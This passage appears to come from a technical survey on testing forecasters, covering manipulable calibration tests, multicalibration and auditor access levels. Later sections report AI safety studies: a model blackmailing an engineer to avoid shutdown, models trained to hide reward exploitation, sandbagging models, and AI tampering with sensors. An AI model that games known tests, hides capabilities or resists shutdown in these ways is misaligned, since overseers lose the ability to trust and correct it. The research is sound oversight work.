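where $R(n)$ is the online method's bound on total bias. With 100 tests, 100,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 0.07. The tests used with defensive forecasting must be continuous in the forecast, but people's reactions need not be. A school may, for instance, help every student whose forecast is below a cutoff.

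Low bias can still accompany a poor result. Suppose every student in a school has a 0.4 chance of graduating without help and a 0.7 chance with it, and the school helps students whose forecast is below 0.5. Then no single forecast matches the student's actual chance. A student with a forecast of 0.4 gets help and has a 0.7 chance of graduating, while a student with a forecast of 0.7 gets no help and has a 0.4 chance.

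The forecaster can still pass gradual tests by forecasting slightly less than 0.5 for a random third of the students and slightly more for the rest. Half of the students then graduate, as forecast, although 70 percent would have graduated if all had received help. A sharp test at the cutoff would detect the problem, because the forecasts just below 0.5 are too low by 0.2 and those just above it are too high by 0.1.

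Perdomo proves that suitable tests make the forecasts "performatively stable", meaning that no rival in a stated class has a much lower squared error on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's own predictions. But a rival's forecasts might have led to different outcomes.

In Perdomo's example, the probability of the outcome is 0.01 higher than the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 lower otherwise. Randomizing between 0.5 and a slightly higher number gives almost no bias on any continuous test, but the average squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any fixed forecast could produce. A forecaster who always says 0 has an average squared error of only 0.01 but a bias of −0.01 per round, so an overseer who insisted on a smaller bias would reject these much more accurate forecasts.

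Kim and Perdomo avoid the circularity by forecasting the outcome separately for each possible decision. In the school example, the forecaster would report a student's chance of graduating as 0.4 without help and 0.7 with it, and the school could choose according to its own aims. Their tests compare real and simulated outcomes under decision rules such as "help everyone below the median test score". To learn these forecasts, they need data from randomly assigned decisions, as in a medical trial. Otherwise the students who received help might differ from the others in ways that also affect graduation.

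### When overseers test only where they have seen failures

Bias bounties and many audits begin when somebody notices a failure, so the forecaster's past behaviour determines which tests exist. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the possible consequences.

A forecaster handles 1,000 kinds of case, with 1,000 rounds of each. Its forecasts are 0.2 too high on 200 of these kinds. Overseers often look at 100 of those 200, and each review has a 50 percent chance of finding the error in any one of them. They rarely look at the other 100, where the chance is 1 percent. Whenever they find an error, they add a test for that kind of case, and the forecaster corrects the error. The table shows the average results.

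| Reviews completed | Errors left where people often look | Errors left where people rarely look | Errors the next review finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 51 |
| 2 | 25 | 98 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 95 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 90 | 1 |

After ten reviews, the overseers find 98 percent fewer errors per review than at the start, but 45 percent of the original errors remain. The forecaster passes all of the about 110 tests on the list. A theorem about a fixed class of tests can be correct here, but it limits the bias only on the tests in that class, not on the 90 kinds of case for which nobody wrote a test.

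In this model the forecaster does nothing to avoid review. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training could strengthen the effect. They consider a plan in which AI agents take over research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. The research is supposed to produce a probability that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals.

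Developers train these agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors human judges notice but may leave the ones they systematically miss. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that agents may make unfamiliar mistakes, and that a large volume of AI-written research may leave reviewers less time to check each piece.

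There are several objections, and Bowkis and colleagues raise some of them themselves. Reviewers also miss errors in human research. For example, physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and the theory of relativity led them to abandon it. In most fields, later work corrects such mistakes. Many errors by current AI systems are also easy to catch. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating.

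Bowkis and colleagues reply that correction works best where people can test ideas easily and safely. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, a dangerous system may be in use before anyone discovers the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes the same difficulty as a trade-off, since the most direct feedback is often the least safe. These arguments make the concentration of errors plausible but don't measure its size. The concern is weaker for forecasts with recorded outcomes, such as hospital readmissions, because people can check them without judging whether an argument is convincing.

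### Restoring coverage

Overseers can cover the neglected cases by choosing tests independently of the forecaster's record. In the model, suppose they pick 100 of the 1,000 kinds of case at random after the tenth review. They would expect to find about nine errors, and the chance of finding none is less than 1 in 10,000. Each error is easy to recognize because a bias of 0.2 over 1,000 rounds adds up to 200, while random variation has a standard deviation of at most 16. They can use the sample to estimate how many errors remain, but it doesn't guarantee small bias on the kinds it leaves out.

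A class stated in advance can give that guarantee. The overseers could include a test for each of the 1,000 kinds from the start, whether or not anyone has seen a failure there. Noarov and colleagues give a bound that adapts to a test's size and grows slowly with the number of tests. Leaving out its constant, the permitted bias on a kind with 1,000 rounds is about 158 for a list of 110 tests and about 168 for all 1,000. But the overseers must be able to name the kinds of case beforehand.

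Neither remedy helps if reviewers look at an error and fail to recognize it. For this, Bowkis and colleagues suggest exercises in which one team hides errors in a body of research and another tries to find them, as well as trials on finished research problems with known answers. The share of hidden errors that the second team finds measures how well the review process catches errors of that type, but it may be a poor guide to types that nobody thought to hide.

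## Passing known tests without knowing anything

Forecasters can pass many tests just by correcting their past errors, so passing such a test doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about the outcomes. A test is manipulable if a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the outcomes can pass it. Calibration was an early example, as Foster and Vohra proved in 1998. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls the research that followed "strategic hypothesis testing".

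### The tester and the expert

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a game with three steps:

1. A tester announces a test.
2. An expert sees the test and announces a theory, which gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history.
3. The outcomes arrive, and the test either rejects the theory at some point or never does.

A test here accepts or rejects the whole record, for example by rejecting it if the average error is too large. A theory contains many forecasts that the expert never has to make. For three rounds of 0/1 outcomes, it contains seven forecasts (one for the first round, two for the second and four for the third), but the expert has to make only the three that apply to the outcomes that occur.

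The test must meet two conditions. First, if the outcomes follow the announced theory, the test must reject that theory with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Second, the test must be future-independent, meaning that if it rejects one theory after some history, it also rejects every other theory that has made the same forecasts up to then. A tester who receives only one forecast per round can run only future-independent tests.

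Olszewski and Sandroni's Proposition 1 covers every test of this kind. For any small $\delta > 0$, the expert can choose a theory at random in such a way that, for every sequence of outcomes,

$$\Pr[\text{the test ever rejects}] \le \varepsilon + \delta .$$

The expert needs to know the test but nothing about the outcomes. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, such an expert passes with probability at least 94 percent, however long the record is.

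### Keeping the average error near zero

In the simplest example, the expert doesn't need to randomize. Suppose the test rejects if the average of forecast minus outcome is at least 0.1 in absolute value at any time from round 1,000 onwards. The expert can pass by using the one-test version of defensive forecasting, forecasting 0.5 in the first round and then whichever of 0 or 1 offsets the total error so far.

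| Round | Forecast | Outcome | Total error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |

The ignorant expert's total error is always 0.5 in size, so after 1,000 rounds the average error is 0.0005. An expert who truthfully says 0.5 before each of 1,000 coin flips typically scores worse, with an average error of about 0.016.

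A more demanding test does not solve the problem. Another of their examples compares the theory with a rival that adds a fixed amount to every forecast of 0.5 or less and subtracts the same amount from every higher forecast. The test rejects the theory unless the observed outcomes become ever less likely under the rival relative to the theory. An expert who randomizes suitably can be nearly certain of passing, even though it is not obvious in advance which of the two will fit the outcomes better.

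### Why an ignorant expert can pass

The proof reverses the order of play, as Hart's argument for calibration did. If the expert knew nature's probability distribution over sequences of outcomes, the expert could announce it and pass with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, because the test rarely rejects the true distribution. Ky Fan's minimax theorem then implies that some random choice of theory passes with almost the same probability on every sequence.

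Most of the work is in meeting the conditions of Fan's theorem. Olszewski and Sandroni allow the expert only finitely many forecast values in each round. They space these values more closely from round to round, so that all the rounding together changes the probability of any event by less than $\delta$. They also need the test to be future-independent. If such a test rejects a theory in round 50, it rejects every theory that made the same forecasts up to round 50, even if their later forecasts differ. This property gives the continuity that Fan's theorem requires.

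### What a pass proves

A pass shows that the forecasts had the tested property on the actual record, such as a small average error. It is almost no evidence that the expert knew anything. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the expert is informed. An ignorant expert passes with a probability of at least 94 percent, so even if informed experts always pass, a pass raises the tester's 50 percent to at most 51.5 percent. (This calculation is an inference from the theorem, and assumes that an ignorant expert would use the best strategy.)

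In Olszewski and Sandroni's example, a contract gives the expert a reward worth 1 but imposes a penalty worth 10 if the test rejects the theory. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an informed expert expects to lose at most 0.5 in penalties, and an ignorant expert at most 0.6, even under the worst possible outcomes. Both accept because the reward is larger, so the tester learns nothing from the expert's decision. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) drops the test and lets the payments depend directly on the outcomes. If experts can gather information after signing, some such contracts attract only those who can learn.

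### Asking for the whole theory

A future-dependent test can also use forecasts for histories that never happened. *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) showed that such a test can fail every ignorant expert on some sequences, however the expert randomizes. The proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructed such a test explicitly without this assumption.

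The tester starts from a fixed list of sequences, such as all those with only finitely many 1s. The neighbourhood of a listed sequence consists of all other sequences that share its first $t$ outcomes. For each one, the tester picks the smallest $t$ for which the expert's theory gives the neighbourhood a probability within a set limit, say 1/32 for the first listed sequence, 1/64 for the second and so on. The theory fails if the outcomes fall in any of these neighbourhoods. The limits add up to 1/16, so the true theory fails with probability at most 1/16. The full test repeats the procedure with ever smaller limits and rejects the theory only if it fails every time, which has probability zero if the theory is true.

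This part of the test can depend on what an expert would have forecast after outcomes that never happened. Suppose the first listed sequence is 0 forever. Expert A says that every outcome is a fair coin flip. Expert B agrees, except that if the first five outcomes were all 0, B would be certain that every later outcome is 0. The neighbourhood consists of sequences that begin with five 0s for A, and four for B. B gives four 0s a probability of 1/16, but half of that belongs to the listed sequence, which doesn't count. If the outcomes begin 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, both experts have forecast 0.5 all five times, but this part of the test rejects only B, because of what B would have forecast after a fifth 0.

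Choosing a theory at random doesn't help an ignorant expert pass, because the test uses the same list of sequences for every theory. If the outcomes are close enough to any listed sequence, they fall in the neighbourhoods of nearly all the theories the expert might have drawn. The minimax proof no longer works because forecasts about the distant future can now change the verdict on the present.

This exception can help a tester only if the tester has more data than the expert planned for. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, prove that an ignorant expert can pass any test that rarely rejects the truth, for any number of rounds fixed in advance. An expert who expects 10,000 rounds of data can therefore prepare to pass all of them, even if the tester uses the whole theory.

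The sequences on which an ignorant expert fails may also be unlikely. They form a topologically large set, but for any single probability distribution over sequences, the expert can arrange to pass on a set of sequences whose probability is as close to 1 as desired. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that their test would probably catch an ignorant expert.

Few people could write down a forecast for every possible history, but someone with a forecasting program's code could run it on histories that never happened. Asking for forecasts a fixed number of rounds ahead, such as a week instead of a day, is not enough. Olszewski and Sandroni note that their Proposition 1 still holds for such forecasts.

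### Ruling out some theories

A tester can do better by refusing certain theories from the start. In a simplified version of an example from *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, experts may not give any forecast between 0.2 and 0.8. After 100 rounds, an expert passes if the forecasts gave the actual record at least 20 times its probability under fair coin flips.

An expert who truthfully says 0.2 or 0.8 in every round has more than a 99 percent chance of passing. But if the outcomes are coin flips, no strategy has more than a 5 percent chance. An ignorant expert must therefore have at least a 95 percent chance of failing on at least one sequence of 100 outcomes. An expert who knew that sequence in advance would pass easily by forecasting only 0s and 1s.

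This test uses only the forecasts actually made and passes or fails the expert after a fixed number of rounds, but it rejects an expert who truthfully says 0.5. The choice of excluded theories also matters, because Proposition 1 still applies if the tester instead allows only forecasts between, say, 0.1 and 0.9.

### Comparing experts with one another

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) describes cross-calibration, a test of several experts at once. In each round, all the experts announce their forecasts simultaneously. The tester then groups the rounds by the combination of forecasts and checks each expert's calibration within each group.

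Suppose that on 1,000 days one expert gives a 40 percent chance of rain and another gives 30 percent. If it rains on 300 of those days, the first expert fails, even if it rained on 40 percent of all the days when that expert said 40 percent. The frequency of rain can't match both forecasts, so if the experts keep disagreeing in this way, at least one of them must fail.

An expert who knows the true probabilities passes with certainty in the long run, whatever the others do. An ignorant expert in the same group can pass only by staying close to the true probabilities from some round onwards. The ignorant expert can't do this by copying, because each expert sees the others' forecasts only after the round. Feinberg and Stewart prove that any strategy of an ignorant expert fails for all true processes outside a topologically small set, though they give no uniform limit on how long the expert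 takes to fail.

Even when every expert is ignorant, a slightly stricter version of the test prevents any two of them from passing together, except on a topologically small set of outcome sequences. One of them might still pass, because an expert who knows the others' strategies faces only an ordinary calibration test with more conditions. Some experts who know the true probabilities also fail the stricter version, for example when those probabilities gradually rise towards the boundary between two forecast ranges.

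These results assume that the experts randomize independently. Ignorant experts who share their random draws can act as a single expert and pass the tests together. This suggests that two copies of one AI model that use the same random numbers would not count as two experts.

### Secret tests and later inventions

Proposition 1 assumes that the expert knows the test, but a correct guess is enough. Olszewski and Sandroni extend the result to a tester who draws the test at random, provided the expert knows the odds. The same argument applies because a truthful expert passes with high probability on average over the tests, so some random choice of theory does nearly as well on average for every sequence of outcomes. This guarantee requires that the outcomes do not depend on which test the tester drew. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni give a random test for which, once the draw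 is fixed, the expert fails almost surely on some sequences.

The guarantee disappears if the expert doesn't know the odds. Olszewski and Sandroni show this with two rounds, which have four possible records: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each record has a test that rejects a theory only if that record occurs and the theory gave it a probability below 5/8. These are poor tests, since they may reject a truthful expert almost 5/8 of the time. A theory can give 5/8 or more to only one record, so however the expert randomizes, some record receives 5/8 or more with probability at most 1/4. If the tester has chosen that record's test and the record occurs, the expert passes with probability at most 1/4. An expert who knew the test would give its record 5/8 and be sure to pass.

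These papers prove no theorem extending the results on secret tests to tests invented later, so that step is an inference. A forecaster who could not anticipate a new test is in much the same position as an expert who doesn't know the odds. Passing the new test can therefore be evidence of knowledge, unlike passing an announced test. For example, if the outcomes alternate, the expert who keeps the overall average error near zero would have an average error of size 1 on an unannounced test of the even rounds.

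Passing a new test is stronger evidence of knowledge the less likely an ignorant forecaster was to pass it. If the test belongs to a wide class that the forecaster had prepared for, an ignorant forecaster with the same preparation would also have passed. Failing the test counts against the forecaster only if the test would rarely reject the true probabilities, and a test that the tester fitted to the outcomes does not meet that condition.

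AI training offers an analogy. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 good responses to similar scenarios lowered this to 15 percent. Training it on responses that also included ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and using a larger set of these responses lowered it to about 1 percent.

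Training a model on scenarios like the test improved its results on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Training on a different dataset, in which the model advises people who face ethical dilemmas, matched the improvement with about 1/28 as much data and gave better results on an audit.

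This is only an analogy, because the theorem concerns an expert who picks forecasts in order to pass. Here the developers chose the training data, and the experiment does not show that the model was trying to pass a test.

### Useful forecasts from an ignorant forecaster

Whether a forecaster's ignorance matters depends on what people want the forecasts for. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that manipulability is good news for a forecaster who aims to be calibrated. Calibrated forecasts can also be useful to others. Suppose a company sells one-day insurance that pays \$100 if it rains, priced at \$100 times the forecast probability. If every customer buys every day, the company's total profit or loss on each customer is \$100 times the total error. The ignorant expert's total error is 0.5, so that amount is \$50, however many days pass.

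If customers can choose which days to buy insurance, the company needs small bias on those days as well as a small total error. That expert's forecasts after the first day are all 0 or 1, so customers would take the insurance only when it was free. A multicalibrated forecaster can keep the bias small on the days when customers buy by including tests for those days.

Other decisions require forecasts that distinguish between days. A constant forecast can be calibrated, but *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) notes that it is useless for choosing actions that depend on the situation. For instance, a farmer could not use it to choose a dry day for the harvest.

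A calibrated forecaster may even know more than the forecasts reveal. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies experts who forecast in their own interest while passing a calibration test. Suppose the chance of rain is 20 percent on half of 1,000 days and 80 percent on the other half, and people buy an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50 percent. An expert who earns a commission on umbrellas can forecast 50 percent every day. These forecasts are calibrated, and people buy twice as often as they would with truthful forecasts. A test on the drier days would find a bias of about +150, but only if the tester can tell which days those are.

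In *You won't harm me if you fool me*, Echenique and Shmaya design a test for a decision maker who already has a theory and is considering replacing it with an expert's. The test always accepts a true theory, and it accepts a false one only if adopting it would do the decision maker no substantial harm compared with keeping the old theory.

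## What a test may see of the forecaster

A forecaster that predicts 0.5 every time may have much more information than that, but forecasts and outcomes alone may not reveal it. An auditor who can request its forecasts for other cases, or read its code, can run more tests. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access and prove that passing the tests at the levels with more access can require a far larger forecaster.

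### Four levels of access

The table applies them to the medical board that audits survival forecasts.

| Access | What the test may use | Example of what it selects |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The patient's file and an outcome | Smokers who survived |
| Sample access | Also the forecast for this patient | Survivors with a forecast of 0 |
| Oracle access | Also forecasts for any other files the board submits | Survivors whose forecast would change sharply if one lab value changed slightly |
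| Code access | The program's full code | Survivors for whom the program computed a 1 that it never reported |

Even without access to the program, the board can find errors in the average forecast for a whole group. If 1,000 smokers have an average survival forecast of 0.6, about 600 of them survive in the simulated data, which the board can compare with the 500 who survive in the real data.

Suppose every patient has a 0.5 chance of survival, but the program forecasts 0 for a random half of the patients and 1 for the rest. About half of every recognisable group survives, which matches the average forecast, so a board without the forecasts does not detect the problem. With sample access, the board finds that about 250 of 1,000 patients had a forecast of 0 and survived, while the simulated data contain no such patients.

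Oracle access helps when forecasts are right on average but wrong for some group of patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have a forecast of 0.6 and 600 survive. For 200 of them, a slight change in one lab value would change the forecast sharply, and only 80 of these survive instead of the expected 120. The board can identify these 200 if it has oracle access, by submitting altered files to the program. With sample access, it sees only the forecast of 0.6 for each patient and would have to work out what the program would forecast for the altered files.

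*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes an audit of this kind. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could request predictions for any inputs but could not see the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers planted flaws in the models for it to find. In a secondary condition, it audited two unflawed neural networks with access to their weights.

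To see what code access can add, suppose a program uses a secret key in its code to compute a 0 or a 1 for each patient, then discards that number and forecasts 0.5. It computes a 1 for 500 of 1,000 patients, and 400 of these survive. The forecasts for these 500 patients sum to 250, so the bias is 250 − 400 = −150. Queries don't reveal the discarded number because every answer is 0.5, but a board with the code can compute it and find the bias. A test with the key already written into it would find the same bias without the code, so the benefit of code access depends on which tests the class already contains.

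### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Passing the no-access tests is equivalent to multiaccuracy, which requires the average forecast in every group in a class to be close to the share of the group's members with outcome 1. The test for a group accepts members of that group with outcome 1. If smokers make up 20 percent of patients and the forecasts for them are too high by 0.05 on average, the test for smokers accepts simulated data more often than real data by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and this difference is the test's advantage.

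Conversely, any no-access test defines two groups: the patients it would accept with outcome 1 and those it would accept with outcome 0. If the average forecast in each group is accurate to within $\varepsilon/2$, the test's advantage is at most $\varepsilon$.

The equivalence between sample access and multicalibration works in the same way, but the error levels change more. With ten forecast values and groups of at least 10 percent of the population, Dwork and colleagues guarantee calibration to within 0.1 if no test has an advantage above 0.0001. Conversely, calibration to within 0.025 keeps every advantage below 0.1.

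### Building a forecaster that withstands inspection

With oracle or code access, changing the forecaster also changes which patients a test selects. Dwork and colleagues deal with this by correcting a draft step by step. The draft starts by forecasting 0.5 for everyone. If some test $A$ accepts real data more often than simulated data by $\Delta$, and $\Delta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, each forecast changes to

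$$p_i + \frac{\Delta}{2}\big(A(i,1;p) - A(i,0;p)\big),$$

or to the nearest number between 0 and 1 if the result falls outside that range. For example, if surviving smokers make up 10 percentage points more of the real data than of the simulated data, every smoker's forecast rises by 0.05.

Each correction lowers the average squared distance from the true probabilities by at least $\tfrac34\varepsilon^2$. This distance starts at no more than 0.25, so there can be at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ corrections, or 33 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The current draft answers any queries a test makes. The process stops when a draft passes every test, including those that query that draft or read its code.

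The difficulty is that the forecaster grows with each correction, which builds the failed test into it. If the test makes ten queries, the new forecaster also needs ten copies of the previous draft, one for each query. The table gives upper bounds for tests with 1,000 gates, the elementary operations of a circuit. The last column instead covers tests whose size is the square of the code's length, and it leaves out constants and logarithms.

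| Corrections | Sample access | Oracle access, ten queries | Code access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 24,000 | $10^6$ |
| 2 | 7,000 | 507,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 3 | 10,000 | 10.7 million | $10^{24}$ |
| 5 | 16,000 | 4.7 billion | $10^{96}$ |

For tests of size $s$, the bound on the forecaster's size is of order $s/\varepsilon^2$ with sample access. With oracle access and $q$ queries, it is $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, which exceeds $10^{46}$ gates after 33 corrections with ten queries. With code access, the bound depends on how fast the tests' size grows with the code's length. If the size grows only like the square root of the length, the bound is of order $s/\varepsilon^4$. If it grows like a higher power of the length, the bound is doubly exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$. None of these bounds depends on how complicated the true probabilities are.

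Finding the corrections also takes time, because the simple method tries every test before each one. Dwork and colleagues don't expect a much faster method for arbitrary classes of tests, even when the tests have no access to the forecaster. The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of tests, but it grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^4$.

Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, conclude from the code-access construction that, however complicated the outcomes are, there is a forecaster of some size $s$ that passes every test of size up to $s^{100}$, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If a draft of the forecaster fails a test much larger than itself, the next draft incorporates that test and is then tested against even larger ones. Only a limited number of corrections can happen, so some draft must pass.

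In earlier arguments that a forecaster must be larger than the tests it passes, the size of the tests was fixed in advance. Here their size depends on the outcomes, and they may be far too large for any computer to run. For cases described by $n$ bits, Dwork and Tankala give $n^{10^{300}}$ as an illustrative upper limit.

### Small tests that require a large forecaster

Dwork and colleagues also give evidence that passing oracle-access tests can require this much computation. In their example, each case is a network, such as a set of people, some of whom know one another. A clique is a group whose members all know one another, and the outcome is a single bit computed from the number of cliques of a given size.

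Counting large cliques seems to be very hard. A network of 1,000 people contains about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ groups of ten. But a test can count cliques of one size if the forecaster can count those one person smaller:

$$\text{cliques of size } k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{v} \big(\text{cliques of size } k-1 \text{ among the acquaintances of } v\big).$$

We divide by $k$ because the sum counts each clique $k$ times, once for each member. In a group of five people who all know one another, each person's four acquaintances form four triangles, so the number of four-person cliques is 5 × 4/4 = 5.

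The tests form a chain. The first counts the smallest cliques itself. The next uses the forecaster's answers about those cliques to check the forecasts for cliques one person larger, and each later test does the same for the next size up. To correct any occasional errors in the forecaster's answers, the tests also query it about randomly chosen related networks. A forecaster that passes the whole chain must be able to count the largest cliques, even though no single test can count them on its own.

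Many researchers believe that counting $k$-person cliques among $n$ people takes time of order $n^{\alpha k}$ for some constant $\alpha$. If so, no forecaster much faster than this passes every test, even though the tests take time of order $n^3$, up to logarithmic factors, however large $k$ is. With sample access, a forecaster not much larger than the tests would be enough. The oracle-access result uses $\varepsilon = 1/(100k)$, so the forecasts must be more accurate as $k$ grows.

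A weaker assumption, that fast randomized programs can't solve every problem in PSPACE, also rules out fast forecasters. But this result holds only for a much smaller $\varepsilon$ and for outcomes that may take exponential time to generate. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-prediction programs, such as those courts use, should at least be able to query the programs. Similarly, some tests of experts worked only because they used the experts' whole theories, including forecasts for histories that never happened.

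### Interpretability tools as tests

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside trained neural networks, often by reading activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes for a particular input. Anyone with the network's code and weights can compute these, so a tool that reads them can serve as a code-access test. For example, researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that extracts information from activations. It might recover the discarded number in the survival program, and the board could then check the bias on patients for whom that number was 1.

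A test with access to the forecaster's code could do much more than any existing tool can. A guarantee against all such tests up to a given size would also cover interpretability methods of that size that nobody has invented yet. But the known bounds on the forecaster's size make such a guarantee impractical for tests that analyse the code in depth.

Researchers can apply some findings with only sample access once they have written them down. Suppose they study a network for months and conclude that its forecasts are too high for patients transferred from other hospitals. Anyone can apply that rule to a patient's file without seeing the network. Dwork and colleagues prove a general version for auditors who query a program in advance, write down $t$ bits of notes, and lose access before seeing the case. A sample-access class covers these auditors if it includes a version of each test for every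 possible note. This multiplies the number of tests by $2^t$, so a 1,000-bit note adds about 693 to the natural logarithm of that number. The same argument works if the notes come from reading the code.

Other interpretability questions concern the reasons for a forecast. Suppose a program predicts pneumonia from chest scans but relies on a label that shows which hospital made the scan. A test can read the code and output 1 whenever the program uses the label. The test's output is the same for real and simulated outcomes, so $A(i,1;p) - A(i,0;p)$ is zero and so is the test's advantage.

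A forecaster can therefore pass every code-access test and still rely on the label. If the label predicts pneumonia well, a test that also uses the outcomes may find no bias either. But the forecasts may fail at a new hospital where the label no longer indicates which patients are ill.

### Different mechanisms behind the same forecast

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems safe, is concerned about systems that choose actions by predicting what sensors will show. Such a system may predict that cameras will show smiling people because an action would make people happy, or because the action would feed the cameras a false picture. Both predictions can be correct, so tests based on the camera recordings find no bias. ARC hopes to use the predictor's internal computations to distinguish the two cases.

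ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the problem with a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test picks a number $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail for most choices of $a$. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every $a$ because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561. Numbers like this are called Carmichael numbers. Someone who knew only the Fermat test and searched for a prime with some rare property might find a Carmichael number instead.

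A better test can tell the two mechanisms apart. When divided by 561, $2^{280}$ leaves remainder 1 and $2^{140}$ leaves remainder 67, so $67^2$ also leaves remainder 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only numbers below it whose squares leave remainder 1, so 561 is not prime. The better test takes little extra computation, but there is no obvious way to derive it automatically from the Fermat test. ARC points out that people knew the Fermat test long before they found reliable fast tests in the 1970s.

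ARC knows of no function with clearly distinct mechanisms that every known efficient program fails to tell apart. But the essay's author gives only about a 20 percent chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. One reason for doubt is that such a claim, if true, would be a remarkable fact about all circuits, and people have not searched thoroughly for counterexamples.

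If some mechanisms can't be told apart efficiently, interpretability won't solve the problem, because no efficient method could identify the mechanism behind a given prediction. One alternative ARC considers is adding enough redundant sensors that tampering with them is harder than doing the intended task.

### When auditors gain access

A guarantee for sample-access tests does not cover code-access tests outside its class. The program that always forecasts 0.5 may pass every sample-access test in a class and still have a bias of −150 on patients for whom it computed a 1. The guarantee remains true after the board obtains the code, but it doesn't apply to the board's new test.

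The class of tests can grow without anyone deciding to enlarge it. Suppose a hospital promises that its forecasts are unbiased on every test its auditors can run. When someone invents a new kind of probe, the promise covers more tests, but the proof still covers only the old class. The auditors can apply the probe to earlier forecasts only if someone kept the model that made them.

Overseers can resume the correction procedure from the existing forecaster. If the population stays the same, the limit of 33 corrections for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ applies to all such upgrades combined, because each correction lowers the same squared error. The forecaster may still grow very large if the tests read its code.

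It takes less compute to freeze the network and let a separate forecaster use its activations as part of the context. Probes are then ordinary tests of the context, and the online methods for large classes can cover many of them at once, including probes chosen later. This approach doesn't cover tests that use the added forecaster's code.

### How much access has helped auditors

In theory, more access can't make an auditor worse, because the auditor can ignore it. Experiments with language models have had more mixed results. The experiments concern hidden behaviours instead of biased forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence about the tests discussed here.

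In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its scoring and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different access to the model then investigated it without knowing what it was hiding. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. With only four teams, it is hard to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

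In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that sandbag, or hide a capability during an evaluation. One group prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a group of auditors tried to identify the sandbaggers, with more access at each stage. In the first phase, the auditors could spend 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes for deception. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

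The probes detected deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, but also raised false alarms about harmless models trained to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But training also improved some harmless models, and the auditors still misjudged three of the five. They also had more time with the same models, so the improvement from one correct judgment to two is weak evidence about the value of access.

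Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, so they could repeat the comparison many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

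| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. Tools that did use them raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and the training against confessing was relatively weak. With stronger training against confessing, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

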